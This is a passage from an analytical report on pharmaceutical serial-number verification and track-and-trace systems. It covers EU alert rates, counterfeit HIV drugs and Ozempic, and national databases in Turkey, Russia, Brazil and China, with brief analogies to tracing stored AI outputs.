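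The first correction to this ratio concerns the alert rate, because Queirós does not say what it is a percentage of. Fimvo describes the Finnish rate as one alert for every 10,000 verification actions, which suggests that the European rate also refers to scans, but a national body may calculate its rate differently. EMVO changed its method in 2021, according to TraceLink, so earlier rates are not directly comparable. If the percentage refers instead to the 10 billion packs, there would be 8 million alerts a year, or about 7 million if it refers only to the packs that pharmacies decommission. This uncertainty does not change the overall result much.

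The case count is the less reliable figure in the comparison. The EMA's figure covers only centrally authorised medicines, which have a single licence for the whole EU, such as the diabetes drug Ozempic. National authorities handle cases involving nationally authorised drugs, and nobody adds these up for Europe. One case can also involve many packs, and the authorities may have learned of it from something other than an alert.

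A more generous calculation allows for this. The German government told parliament that authorities had reported about twenty cases of falsified medicines a year in the EU's legal supply chain since 2000. Suppose that each case involves 1,000 packs, that pharmacies scan every one of them, and that every scan raises an alert. The 1,000 is only a guess for illustration. The share of alerts that are real is then

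share = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of scans that involve a fake, s is the chance that a fake raises an alert, and f is the chance that a genuine pack does. Here 20,000 fakes among 14 billion scans make p about 1.4 in a million, and s is 1. The result depends almost entirely on f:

| Rate of false alerts (f) | False alerts a year | Real alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08%, Europe in December 2025 | 11.2 million | about 1 in 560 |
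| 0.05%, EMVO's target | 7 million | about 1 in 350 |
| 0.01%, Finland in 2025 | 1.4 million | about 1 in 70 |

So even a system that caught every fake and met its target would raise hundreds of false alerts for each real one. For half of all alerts to be real at the present rate, one scan in 1,250 would have to involve a fake. That is more than 11 million fakes a year, and nobody suggests that the legal supply chain has anything like that many.

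This helps explain why some pharmacists stopped scanning. A pharmacist who assumes that an alert is a computer error will nearly always be right, and may work for decades without meeting an exception. Germany's experience was consistent with this. As of April 2020, the government knew of no falsification or illegal distribution route that an alert in the national system had uncovered, although users were scanning more than 6 million packs a day, according to the Left Party. The system had been running for only fourteen months, so this is better evidence about its first phase than about the system today.

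One remedy is to sort the alerts by how suspicious they are. A wrong expiry date on every box of a lot points to a bad upload, whereas the same serial number in pharmacies in two cities is much harder to explain innocently. EMVO's current programme includes categorising alerts and analysing their root causes. Searching billions of stored AI outputs for one suspect text raises the same problem. If true matches are very rare, even a tiny rate of accidental matches will produce mostly wrong leads, unless the searcher has other evidence to narrow the search.

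### Why the Commission could not measure the effect

EU law required the Commission to report within five years on whether the measures keep falsified medicines out of the legal supply chain. The Commission concluded in its July 2024 report that it could not yet tell.

One reason is the lack of a baseline. Before the regulation, neither the EMA nor the national authorities consistently monitored falsifications, and the EMA kept its records of falsified medicines together with those of other problems such as thefts. The second reason is that member states have no common definition of a confirmed case. Each has its own procedure for deciding when an alert becomes a suspected case and when a suspected case is confirmed, and there is no central file of the results.

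The available counts show how little can be done without these. One comes from a Commission questions-and-answers page that Chemycal, a regulatory news service, reposted:

| What was counted | Period | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases reported in the EU's legal supply chain (German authorities) | 2000–2020 | not given | about 20 |
| Potential cases (EMA) | 2011–2016 | 30 | 5 |
| Notifications to the Commission | 2013–2017 | 400 | 80 |
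| Confirmed cases, centrally authorised medicines (EMA) | 2019–2024 | 11 | about 2 |

The fall in the EMA's figures from five cases a year to two could be entirely a matter of definition, because the first figure counts potential cases and the second only confirmed ones. In the years that both sources cover, the Commission's count of notifications is sixteen times the EMA's figure, presumably because it covers a wider range of incidents.

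Some cases probably also went undetected because so many packs were not scanned, as the Commission acknowledged. It still wrote in its summary that there had been "substantial and steady progress in detecting falsified medicines" since the rules came into force. That is hard to reconcile with its finding that no reliable data on trends exist, and the finding is better supported.

### Does it make falsification more expensive?

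The Commission claims more firmly that the rules increase the obstacles and costs for criminals. It has no measurement of this either, but the claim follows fairly directly from how the system works.

A falsifier who copies one genuine number onto 500 fake boxes can get at most one past the scanners. To sell all 500 through pharmacies without an alert, the falsifier needs 500 different genuine numbers, all still active, and must sell each fake before a pharmacist scans the matching real box. Getting those numbers takes access to many real packs or to someone's data on them.

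The protection weakens where pharmacies do not scan. If they skip 26% of packs and the fakes are spread evenly, 130 of the 500 boxes reach patients unchecked. If they skip 10%, 50 do. The other boxes should still raise several hundred alerts on a single number, a pattern that would stand out even among millions of errors. The claim about costs therefore seems right in direction, but it is unknown how much falsification the system has deterred.

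Insiders are a harder problem. The German parliamentary questions raised a criticism from the *Pharmazeutische Zeitung*, a pharmacists' journal, about Lunapharm, a company that had put illegally traded cancer medicines on the German market. Importers who relabel foreign packs generate new serial numbers for them. The journal argued that a company like Lunapharm could have uploaded its own numbers, and the boxes would have passed as genuine. The government replied that the system can expose a falsification if a check of the number or the seal raises suspicion. That does not answer the criticism, because a number that a dishonest company has properly uploaded raises no suspicion.

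Theft creates a similar gap. The study behind the Commission's report describes a colon cancer medicine that thieves took from hospitals, tampered with and sold back into the legal supply chain under false credentials, through both authorised and unauthorised wholesalers. Drug companies must now decommission the serial numbers of stolen packs, but only if they know those numbers. Detecting packs that someone has opened and resealed depends heavily on the anti-tampering device, which the Commission found can be less effective because there are no precise requirements for its design.

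If the system prevented all of the roughly twenty cases a year that the German government mentioned, each would cost between €10 million and €42 million to prevent, based on the 2015 forecast. That may be worth the expense, since one case can harm many patients and the databases have other uses, such as recalls and reimbursement. But every national authority that answered the study's survey thought the supply chain in its area had been safe before the rules existed, as did wholesalers and pharmacists. There may not have been much falsification in pharmacies to prevent.

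### Following a pack across a border

The Commission also said the system is valuable to investigators, and all 19 national authorities in its survey use the databases to investigate. The data they can see depends heavily on the country where the pack was scanned.

Suppose a company makes a pack for sale in both Austria and Germany. When a pharmacist in Vienna decommissions it, the Austrian database notifies the hub, and the number becomes inactive in Germany too. A pharmacist in Munich who later scans a copy will get an alert. The German investigator then wants to know who scanned the first pack, and when. That information is in the part of the audit trail, the database's record of operations, that is stored in Austria. The regulation gives an authority access to the database that serves its own territory. It also requires database operators to hand over audit trails immediately when competent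 authorities ask, but the Commission found that in practice a full trail covering more than one country is not immediately available.

In effect, the system shares a number's status across Europe but not its history. Relabelling makes that history even harder to follow, because the database links an imported product's old numbers to its new ones only by batch. An investigator can therefore trace a relabelled pack back to a batch of old numbers, but not to its original number.

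Some of this separation is deliberate. Each company or pharmacy owns the data it generates and can see only that data, plus basic product information and the status of a number. The organisation that runs a database may look into the audit trail only with the data owners' written agreement or to investigate a flagged event. Germany goes further and keeps two corresponding databases, one to which drug companies upload data and one that pharmacies use to scan packs out (ABDA, *securPharm*, 2026). The audit trail rule suggests a model for generation logs, in which a detailed record exists but staff may open it only after a specific alarm. Its weakness is that a system with millions of false alarms, as in the arithmetic above, gives its operator millions of grounds for looking.

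Manufacturers want the EU to switch to track and trace, and some national authorities agree, mainly because they hope it would help them manage shortages. The Commission noted that the current system was not designed for that purpose, and left the question open.

### Falsified medicines outside the pharmacies

Authorities have found most falsified medicines in the illegal supply chain, often on unauthorised websites. No pharmacist scans these packs, so the verification system cannot catch them. Falsifiers are drawn to expensive prescription drugs, such as cancer injections, and to "lifestyle" products, such as muscle-building steroids and sexual enhancers, which many people buy online.

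Pharmig's *Großeinsatz gegen gefälschte Arzneimittel* (2026), a press release from the Austrian drug industry's association, reports that an operation coordinated by Europol, the EU's police agency, seized falsified medicines and other illegal products worth about €33 million in 30 countries between April and November 2025. In Ireland alone, the medicines regulator detained 763,027 tablets and other dosage units in 2025, according to Fox's *Over 750,000 illegal medicines detained in 2025*. The detentions included just under 14,000 packages that members of the public had ordered individually, nearly three times as many as in 2024. Many of these packages contained products sold as GLP-1 drugs, which are used for diabetes and weight loss.

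The Commission considers this a success because illegal products "stay in the illegal circuit". Fimvo's *What stood out about 2025?* (2026) similarly says that cooperation along the supply chain kept falsified medicines out of Finland's distribution system. Both may be right. But if the legal chain was already as safe as the national authorities believed, falsifiers would have been selling mostly through other channels before 2019 too, and the same pattern would appear without scanning. Seizures cannot show whether scanning made the difference, because they also rise when customs officers search more parcels.

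## Counterfeit HIV medicine and Ozempic: what serial numbers caught and missed

Court files and regulators' notices often show how a particular fake was discovered, which national totals do not. These records are fairly full for two episodes: the counterfeit HIV medicine that licensed wholesalers sold to American pharmacies until 2021, and the falsified Ozempic, a diabetes drug, that has turned up in Europe and the United States since 2023. Patients discovered the fake HIV medicine, while the fake Ozempic pens in Europe were discovered through a database.

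### Sealed bottles with the wrong tablets

On July 31, 2020, a pharmacy in Brawley, California, delivered a sealed bottle of Biktarvy, Gilead Sciences' once-a-day HIV pill, to a patient's home. The bottle contained headache tablets. The patient returned it two weeks later, and the pharmacist told Gilead.

More reports followed. *Declaration of Susmitha Sunkara* (Sunkara, 2021), a statement to the court by Gilead's director of quality, describes eight bottles of Biktarvy and the related drug Descovy. Patients had found the wrong tablets in seven of them, and for the eighth the declaration mentions only a pharmacist. Three bottles held 300 mg tablets of quetiapine, an antipsychotic whose recommended starting dose for many conditions is 50 mg. Four held other HIV drugs. One patient could neither speak nor walk after taking a quetiapine tablet.

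Pharmacists had little chance of noticing the counterfeits, because they must dispense these drugs in the maker's sealed bottle. Several told Gilead that they had checked the seal. According to Gilead's lawyers in *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Motions* (Potter, Fischer and colleagues, 2021), the counterfeiters often refilled empty Gilead bottles that still had their real labels, then heat-sealed them with a copy of Gilead's foil. A laboratory later found traces of two seals on several of the bottles.

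Janssen had the same problem with its HIV drug, Symtuza. Its *Counterfeit Product Labeled as Symtuza* (2020) reported at least three bottles with different tablets inside and advised pharmacists who had bought from unauthorised distributors to open a bottle and compare the tablets with a picture.

### Forged purchase histories

Forged paperwork was a larger part of the fraud than wrong tablets. Gilead Sciences' *Gilead Announces Actions to Remove Counterfeit HIV Medications from U.S. Supply Chain* (2022) counts 85,247 bottles that distributors had sold to pharmacies over two years with forged paperwork. The company had received only a "limited number" of reports of bottles containing the wrong drug.

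Many of the other bottles held real Gilead medicine that a pharmacy had already dispensed. Judge Donnelly's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023), in Gilead's federal lawsuit, describes the route that Gilead alleged. Gilead said collectors bought full and empty bottles for cash, often from patients who were homeless or addicted to drugs. They cleaned off the pharmacy labels and sold the bottles to shell companies. The shell companies sold them to licensed wholesalers, which sold them to pharmacies. A bottle like this is a falsified medicine even if the tablets are right, because the seller has misrepresented its history.

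American law then still required each seller to pass on a drug's transaction history, known in the trade as a "pedigree". Potter and colleagues quote one alleged organiser of the ring, who wrote that he and his partners had "our own custom software that produces our Pedigree". *USA v Adam Brosius, Patrick Boyd and Charles Boyd*, a case page by the anti-counterfeiting group Partnership for Safe Medicines, includes messages from the trial. In one, after a supplier's histories came into question in October 2020, a salesman joked that the supplier should "just fill in whatever info you want".

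All eight of Sunkara's bottles had reached their pharmacies through Safe Chain Solutions, a licensed wholesaler in Maryland, and all eight had false histories. The forms had room for serial numbers, but the sample copies attached to her declaration list only lots and quantities, which was all the law required at the time. Lot numbers were still enough to expose the forgeries once Gilead compared them with its own sales records:

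| What the history stated | What Gilead found | Bottles |
|---|---|---|
| Gilead sold the lot to Drogueria Betances, an authorised distributor in Puerto Rico | Gilead had never sold it that lot, and Betances had never supplied the next company on the list | 3 |
| Gilead sold the bottle in August 2019 | Gilead made the lot in December 2019 | 1 |
| Gilead sold the bottle in September 2019 | Gilead first shipped the lot in January 2020 | 1 |
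| Gilead sold the bottle in January 2021 | Gilead had sold the whole lot by August 2020 | 1 |
| Gilead sold the bottle to a company that is not an authorised distributor | Gilead had never sold Biktarvy to that company | 2 |

A pharmacist could have caught the last two, because Gilead publishes the names of its 16 authorised American distributors for these drugs, but catching the others would have required asking Gilead or the distributor. One sample history also covers 156 bottles of Biktarvy from more than 30 lots. That mix would be odd in a purchase from a large distributor, but it would be expected if collectors had bought the bottles a few at a time on the street.

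According to Gilead Sciences' *Second Amended Complaint* (2021), Safe Chain altered a forged drug history before sending it to Gilead. The version it gave one pharmacy showed a direct sale from Gilead to an unauthorised company. When Gilead asked for the same document, Safe Chain sent a version with an authorised distributor added at the top. The files' metadata showed that Safe Chain had created the first on January 8, 2021, the day of the sale, and the second on February 19, three days before sending it to Gilead.

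### From the bottle to the people behind it

Gilead could tell from the lot number that a bottle's history was false, but not where the bottle had really been. The pharmacies knew who had sold them the bottles, which led Gilead to Safe Chain. Gilead asked Safe Chain for its supplier's name on September 11, 2020, and got it more than five months later, on February 22, 2021. The law gave wholesalers at most 48 hours to answer such a question from an official, but that deadline didn't apply to questions from a private company like Gilead. Gilead alleged that during the delay, Safe Chain bought over 8,000 more bottles from that supplier, Gentek, for over $20 million.

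Safe Chain also tried to keep complaints away from Gilead. When a Maryland pharmacy reported antipsychotic tablets in a Biktarvy bottle in October 2020, Safe Chain's compliance director suggested that the pharmacy return the bottle to Safe Chain and not contact Gilead. Gilead learned of the bottle four months later, after a patient complained about another one from the same pharmacy.

Gilead sued in July 2021 and obtained court orders to seize stock and documents. The documents showed that the wholesalers had bought from at least seven suppliers, nearly all of which had abandoned their offices by the time Gilead's investigators visited. Even a correct company name did not always lead to the person in charge. Gilead alleged that Peter Khaim secretly ran one supplier, Boulevard 9229, while someone he had hired served as its owner on paper and he did business under the name "Alex Kim". Tracing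 the company to him took text messages and bank records. An investigator who has traced an AI output to an account would likewise need other evidence to find the person using it.

Serial numbers could have shortened the search if the owners had recorded them and the bottles still carried them. Gilead could have looked up which distributor actually bought a bottle and asked that distributor which pharmacy got it. The answers would have disproved the forged history and pointed to the area where collectors were buying. But five of the eight bottles were missing a two-dimensional code that Gilead's packager puts on the base. If that code held the serial number, Gilead could not have traced those five bottles this way.

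A simple verification request would have done much less. Gilead had issued the number on a bought-back bottle, and American pharmacies do not have to decommission a number when they dispense the drug, so a query would have returned a positive answer. In the European Union, the first pharmacy's scan would have deactivated the number, and the second sale should have raised an alert. Decommissioning would have protected better against this fraud than the electronic tracing that the United States was building, which helps mainly once somebody has a reason to trace a bottle.

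### How the cases ended

Gilead's lawsuit grew to include about 140 companies and people in 13 states, and by January 2022 the company had carried out seizures at 17 locations. Under the *Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, 2024), Safe Chain and its owners, the brothers Charles and Patrick Boyd, gave up accounts worth $2,730,111.31 and may never again trade in Gilead products, including authentic ones. If they do, Gilead can claim 100 times the wholesale price of whatever they sell. The judgment ended the case only for Safe Chain and the Boyds.

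The criminal penalties were much heavier. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Sentenced*, the Boyds bought and resold more than 28,000 bottles between April 2020 and September 2021. They paid more than $92.8 million, or roughly $3,300 a bottle. A Florida jury convicted them in October 2025 of offences including conspiracy to traffic in medical products with false documentation. In March 2026 Charles Boyd received 20 years in prison and Patrick Boyd 18, and the court ordered them to forfeit $21.85 million. The salesman, Adam Brosius, had pleaded guilty and received 97 months. The Partnership for Safe Medicines lists the case as under appeal.

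Others in the trade had already been sentenced to prison. Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Fake HIV medication reached U.S. pharmacies—and patients* reports that Lazaro Hernandez, whom Gilead's lawsuit had identified as a kingpin, received 15 years in June 2023, and Armando Herrera received four years and three months that December.

The published bottle counts cover different distributors and periods, so they should not be added up. Gilead's count of 85,247 covers several distributors over two years. Gilead also alleged that one of them, Scripts Wholesale, sold over 54,000 bottles with fake histories, a count that starts in 2017. The 28,000 for Safe Chain is the most reliable of the three because it comes from a criminal case that went to trial.

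Patients were still finding fakes after this. Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Gilead Sciences v Heal the World Pharmacy* (2025), which draws on Gilead's complaint against a New York pharmacy, describes a patient who called Gilead in January 2025 because a sealed bottle of Biktarvy was eight tablets short. Gilead's investigators found an old lot number, a fake expiry date and the misspelling "Manfacturaded" on the label. By then, manufacturers had been required to print product identifiers on their packs for more than six years.

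### Ozempic in Europe: numbers that were already inactive

The European database did better in October 2023, when the EMA announced that wholesalers in the EU and the UK had found pens falsely labelled as Ozempic. The pens had German labels and came from wholesalers in Austria and Germany. Their packs carried batch numbers, barcodes and serial numbers from genuine Ozempic, but when staff scanned them, the system showed the serial numbers as inactive. This was how the fakes were first noticed, according to Medical Xpress (2023), although a photograph from the German regulator showed that they also looked quite different from the real pens.

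The scans seem to have caught the pens early enough to keep them from patients. *Falsified Ozempic (semaglutide) pens identified at two wholesalers in the UK* (2023), a notice from the British regulator MHRA, confirmed that the two firms had accounted for all their affected pens and that none had gone to UK patients. The EMA had no evidence that legal pharmacies had dispensed any. But the German regulator could not rule out that some were still in the country's distribution chain, Euronews (2023) reported.

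*OMCL confirms falsification of Ozempic® batches*, from EDQM, the European body that coordinates official medicines laboratories, reports that tests on suspect Ozempic pens found insulin glulisine, a fast-acting insulin, and no semaglutide, Ozempic's active ingredient. An unexpected dose of insulin can cause a dangerous drop in blood sugar.

The fake pens failed verification because someone had already decommissioned the real packs, most likely by dispensing them. Wholesalers have to verify packs that reach them from outside the manufacturer's own network, as these pens did, but the check does not decommission the pack. If the falsifier had copied numbers from boxes still on a pharmacy shelf, any number of copies would have passed at the wholesaler.

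The serial number was less useful for finding the culprit. It identified the genuine pack that the falsifier had copied, and the database's audit trail could show who had scanned that pack out, which might suggest where someone had collected used cartons or data. But neither could show where the fake pens came from, so investigators needed the wholesalers' purchase records to trace them back to Austria and Germany. The German regulator took over coordination on October 11 because several federal states were involved, according to European Pharmaceutical Review. Police were still investigating when the warnings appeared.

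### Ozempic in the United States: genuine lots, fake pens

The American fakes got further, since the FDA found them in the legitimate supply chain on three occasions. FDA (2025) lists the notices:

- **December 2023.** The agency had seized thousands of units. It warned pharmacies and patients about lot NAR0074 with serial number 430834149057, the only serial number in the notice, which implies that the fakes shared it. The carton, pen label, leaflets and needles were all counterfeit.
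- **April 2025.** Novo Nordisk, which makes Ozempic, reported several hundred fakes on April 3, and the FDA seized them six days later. The lot number, PAR0362, was authentic, but the serial numbers, which began with 51746517, were not, according to Partnership for Safe Medicines' *FDA Alert*.
- **December 2025.** Novo Nordisk had reported more fakes on November 18, and the FDA seized dozens. They carried an authentic lot number, PAR1229. The agency told patients to look at the pen's label, where the fakes had the text "EXP/LOT" to the left of the date and lot number and the real pens had it above.

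The manufacturer raised the alarm in both 2025 cases, and the FDA did not say who had spotted the pens in 2023. The numbers were useful mostly after the counterfeits had been detected. In April 2025 a pharmacist could identify a fake by reading eight digits. In December pharmacists could not identify fakes by lot number, because patients had genuine pens from the same lot.

A query to Novo Nordisk about one of the April serial numbers should have returned "no match", but a pharmacy only has to send a query if it suspects the product. The thousands of pens from 2023 should have been even easier to catch, since comparing two boxes would have shown the same serial number on both. But the United States had no shared database that would have flagged the duplicate.

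The seizures shrank from thousands of units to dozens, which could mean that companies now catch fakes sooner. This is weak evidence, because seizures include only unsold pens. The last batch was also discovered after the tracing exemptions for manufacturers and wholesalers ended, though the FDA did not say when those pens entered the supply chain.

### Stolen packs with their own numbers

Thieves have stolen packs of a colon cancer medicine from hospitals and sold them back into legal trade under false credentials. Today each stolen pack would carry its own genuine serial number, so a database would find no duplicate.

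Under today's European rules, whether a check catches a pack stolen from a hospital would depend on when the hospital scans it. If the hospital decommissions packs on delivery, the stolen pack's number is already inactive, and a wholesaler that verifies it will get an alert. If the hospital waits until a nurse needs the medicine, the number is still active and the pack passes. A hospital that has not scanned its stock may also be unable to tell the drug company which numbers to decommission.

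American-style tracing would give an investigator different evidence, because the hospital would be the last recorded owner and the seller would not appear in the chain. Neither system uses the number on the box to check the seller's identity, so the buyer has to look up the seller's licence. Only the seal or a laboratory can show that someone has tampered with the contents.

### One number on 101 packs

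Suppose a falsifier copies the number of one genuine pack onto 100 fakes, and all 101 packs go to different pharmacies while the number is still active. The result depends on the checking rule:

| Rule | Packs that pass | Alerts | Packs nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pharmacy scans and decommissions | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Pharmacies decommission, but skip 10% of packs | 1 | about 90 | about 10 |
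| Pharmacies verify every pack but never decommission | 101 | 0 | 0 |
| Pharmacies verify only suspicious packs | all that they check | 0 | the rest |

Under the strictest rule, only the first pack scanned passes. If the packs arrive in random order, the chance that it is genuine is 1 in 101, or about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, a patient takes home a fake that passed the check, and the genuine pack is among the 100 that raise alerts. The alerts still stop the other 99 fakes and reveal the copying within days or weeks, which is much better than finding out when a patient cannot walk.

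The last rule is close to the American one. A pharmacy that suspected 100 packs would have to verify at least ten, and if all of them carried the copied number, all ten would pass. Tracing by serial number improves on this if one buyer receives several copies, because that buyer's records will contain the same number more than once. If 100 pharmacies receive one copy each, every pharmacy's records look normal. Someone would have to compare the records, or the manufacturer would have to notice unusually many queries about a single pack.

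A valid serial number therefore proves only that the manufacturer issued it. The number may be on a different pack from the one it was issued for, and even the original pack may contain the wrong medicine, as patients discovered when they opened refilled Biktarvy bottles.

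## Turkey, Russia, Brazil and China: one national database for every pack

A national database of every pharmacy's sales would show at once when a copied serial number was sold a second time, unlike the separate records American companies keep. Turkey, Russia, Brazil and China have all tried to build such a database, run either by the state or by a company the state chose. Turkey's has operated since 2010. Russia's failed three months after it became compulsory, Brazil abandoned its system in 2022, and China suspended one in 2016 and has since built another around health insurance.

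This depended more on who could hold and use the data, what pharmacies did when the database was down, and whether anyone had a reason to scan. Differences in technology explain little of it.

### Turkey: no scan, no payment

Turkey built its system mainly to stop people defrauding the state health insurer. Before 2010, a pharmacist cut the barcode off every box sold and sent it to the insurer with the invoice. Because the insurer paid on the basis of these barcodes, printing houses began to make fake ones. A doctor could write a prescription in the name of a patient who knew nothing about it, and a pharmacy could attach a fake barcode and claim for a box it had never sold. *What Makes a National Pharmaceutical Track and Trace System Succeed?* (Parmaksiz, Pisani and Kok, 2020), which draws on interviews with 16 officials, company staff and other experts, reports that this cost an estimated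 US$1 billion a year. *An Application of Pharmaceutical Track & Trace System in Turkey* describes another fraud, in which people took drugs that insurers had already paid for, put them in new boxes and sold them again.

Under the new system, the insurer pays for a box only if the pharmacist scans it. For prescription drugs, it also checks the sale against the patient's prescription. Pharmacies could hardly refuse, because the government had merged three state insurers into one that covered around 95% of the market. One manufacturer described the government's attitude as "I pay the money; I determine the conditions." The EU's rules don't tie payment to scanning, which may help explain why so many packs there went unscanned.

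Turkey's launch still went badly. The first phase, in 2010, covered only manufacturers and pharmacies. One engineer with little experience of large systems wrote the software, which crashed soon after the start, and another developer was given ten days to make it work. The Pharma Letter's *Serious problem detected in Turkey's drug tracking system* (2010) reported that in May an association of drug companies found that some pharmacy scanners could not read the new codes, so registered packs looked unregistered. Wholesalers joined in 2012, according to the Turkish Medicines and Medical Devices Agency's *Turkish pharmaceutical track trace system ITS*. Since then the database has compared each company's report of a sale with the buyer's report of the purchase.

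Companies disliked paying for the system. One manufacturer estimated its investment at about US$5 million, not counting lost production, and a wholesaler estimated its own at around 100 million lira. Some manufacturers expected the system to fail and planned only to appear to comply. The health ministry won them over partly by changing rules that proved impractical. For instance, manufacturers could not scan every box in a shipment, so they began selling in fixed quantities and scanning the shipping case.

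The people Parmaksiz and colleagues interviewed considered the system a success. They said insurance fraud had become very unlikely and falsified medicines had largely disappeared from the regulated supply chain. One official said Turkey once needed 3,000 inspectors for its pharmacies and now needs 100, and the rest inspect factories and distributors. But many of the interviewees had built the system, ran it or worked under it, and the researchers could not confirm the estimates with official data.

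FDAnews' *Turkey's Track-and-Trace System May Offer Example for U.S., EU* (2012) makes a larger claim, crediting the system with helping to remove more than 140 million illicit packs in a little over two years. It does not define "illicit". If the figure includes every pack that the database rejected, scanner faults like those of May 2010 would have inflated it. The claim about insurance fraud is easier to believe, since a printed barcode now works only if it carries a real, unsold number and matches a prescription. But interviewees said falsifiers had turned to over-the-counter products, and some patients buy weight-loss and sexual products online.

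### Russia: what to do when the database fails

Russia's system was more demanding. According to World Pharma Today, foreign manufacturers might have to report up to 36 kinds of event to a central state database, compared with at most seven under the EU's rules. Each pack also needed a cryptographic code. The government cut the code's length from 88 characters to 44 in 2019 and postponed the system's start from January to July 1, 2020. From then on, a company that failed to send data or sent wrong data risked a fine of 50,000 to 300,000 roubles (about $700 to $4,200) and possibly seizure of the goods, according to *Digital labelling of medications* (2020), a note by the law firm ALRUD.

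On September 30, 2020, Russia's system failed and lost data on drugs that companies had already loaded into it. The operator blamed a "technical factor" and said the system was stable, but The Pharma Letter's *Russian government eases labelling requirements for domestic drugmakers* (2020) reported major disruptions to supply. Losing the data was probably worse than a temporary shutdown, because a genuine box whose record is missing looks like one that nobody registered.

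Ten associations, including a national patients' union, then wrote to the prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin. They argued that malfunctions were keeping labelled drugs from patients and that it was no longer technically possible to fix them, according to The Pharma Letter's *Russian pharma trade groups call on govt to act on labelling* (2020). In Tatarstan, pharmacies were afraid to sell unmarked packs because of the fines, Realnoe Vremya's *I need at least five pills until tomorrow* reported. The politician Boris Mendelevich, whom patients had asked for help, also linked some supply interruptions to the pandemic.

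The government responded with a simplified procedure that let companies notify the system of a movement and carry on without waiting for confirmation. *Russian Government simplifies drug marking system*, from Tatarstan's Ministry of Industry and Trade, sets out the terms. Manufacturers still had to print codes and pharmacies still had to scan them at the till, but the steps in between were easier until February 1, 2021. Looser rules for recording deliveries lasted until July 1, 2021. The changes did not apply to medicines in 12 high-cost disease categories.

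For a few months, Russia fell back from track and trace to something close to the European system. An investigator who later wanted to know which wholesaler had handled a pack might find a gap in the record. The ministry argued that the system would fill in the missing steps and analyse the data, which would keep medicines safe and legal, but software can only infer a handover that nobody confirmed.

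The fallback also left old stock to deal with. According to DLA Piper's *Russia Pharmaceuticals Sector Update* (2021), the industry ministry proposed a notification procedure in early 2021 for medicines released before February 1, because these packs were at different stages of the supply chain.

In Turkey, pharmacists could not sell medicine when the system was inaccessible. This kept the records complete but could leave patients without medicine. Russia's procedure was better for patients, though the government should have written it before the shortages began. A sensible rule would let pharmacists sell during an outage and store the scans for later upload. The only drawback would be that any warning about a pack would come late.

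### Brazil: dropped two weeks after the deadline

Brazil passed its traceability law in January 2009. A 2016 law, quoted in *Rastreabilidade de medicamentos*, an article by the software vendor InovaFarma, described a national system to control the production, distribution, sale, dispensing and prescription of medicines. The government moved the deadline to April 2022 after drug makers argued for more time. In August 2021, the directors of Anvisa, the health regulator, voted unanimously to keep the April 28, 2022 deadline, according to TrackTraceRX's *Anvisa passes Regulatory Ruling for drug serialization commencing in 2022* (2021). Anvisa's instructions for companies, *Guia do Sistema Nacional de Controle de Medicamentos* (2022), took effect on April 1.

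On May 11, thirteen days after the deadline, the president signed a law amending the 2009 act. Its official summary, in Diário Oficial da União's *Lei nº 14.338, de 11 de maio de 2022* (2022), mentions only digital package leaflets and gives no reason for ending the national system. The law still provides for a medicine identification system that captures data electronically. But *Bill 3846 and the Brazilian National Drug Control System*, from Optel, which sells serialization equipment, reports that the bill revoked serialization.

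Anvisa objected that the repeal would leave inspectors unable to follow individual packs, move Brazil in the opposite direction from the United States and the EU, and waste the R$4.9 million (about US$1 million) already invested. The first objection is the strongest. The money was small for a national system, and having spent it was no reason to spend more. Drug makers had earlier asked for a delay, which makes cost a plausible motive for the repeal but doesn't prove that they sought it.

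Matos explains in *Brazil requires drug makers to add QR codes in package inserts* that the new law required medicines to carry a QR code that opens the leaflet. The same code can appear on every box of a drug, so scanning it may give a pharmacist no information about the particular box.

### China in 2016: a database run by a competitor

China began introducing electronic codes for medicines in 2005 and required them for certain priority drugs by October 2008. The drug regulator's *关于药品生产经营企业全面实施药品电子监管有关事宜的公告* (2015) then required all drug makers, wholesalers and pharmacies to join the national network by December 31, 2015. The regulator wanted to trace every medicine through every stage of production and sale.

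The regulator owned the database, but Ali Health, an Alibaba affiliate that also sold medicines online, operated it. In January 2016, Yangtianhe, a pharmacy chain from Hunan, sued the regulator. In a speech reproduced in *A pharmacy prosecutes CFDA* (RWTH Aachen, 2016), Yangtianhe's chairman, Li Neng, argued that the law required a public tender, that the regulator had never explained how it chose the operator, and that no law allowed it to make companies upload data to a commercial firm's network. He added that Ali Health could see detailed sales data from every competitor and that consulting firms were already selling statistics based on the codes.

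Li also objected to the cost, estimating that retailers alone would have to spend 15 billion yuan at the start on a system that could not show whether a medicine was any good. He argued that lot numbers were already enough for recalls. Another chain's manager said the initial investment would take more than a quarter of its annual profit, according to RWTH Aachen's *medicine electronic supervision is supposed to be changed into a tracing system* (2016).

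Very little of this money would have gone to Ali Health. It earned HK$37 million (US$4.8 million) in the year to March 2015, nearly all of it from the tracking system, according to a Wall Street Journal article in RWTH Aachen's *Alibaba Health Swallows Bitter Pill, as China Halts Drug-Monitoring System* (2016). If Li's estimate was even roughly right, pharmacies' main expense would have been equipment and staff, whoever ran the database. His complaint that the operator could see its rivals' sales applied more specifically to Ali Health, and a neutral operator could have resolved it.

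The regulator at first defended the system, and the court refused to accept the case. But on February 20 the regulator suspended the rules, as the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Commercial Information Circular No. 201/2016* (2016) confirms. The regulator proposed making companies responsible for tracing their own products. China Economic Review's *Drug regulator ends Alibaba partnership after pharmacy firm files suit* reported, citing the news outlet Caixin, that the regulator would look for a non-profit partner.

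The dispute is relevant to AI logs because an AI provider that ran a search service for all the others could learn about their customers and traffic from the stored outputs, and perhaps from the queries alone.

### China in 2025: the insurer takes over

China brought the codes back through the National Healthcare Security Administration, which runs public health insurance and began collecting them in April 2024. Since July 1, 2025, the agency has paid for a drug only if the seller scans its code, with a temporary exception for older stock without one (傅, 2025, *药品追溯码全面应用 重塑医药产业链格局*). Since January 1, 2026, all pharmacies and medical institutions have had to upload every code. An official said in September 2026 that 99% of the pharmacies and medical institutions in the insurance scheme were scanning codes.

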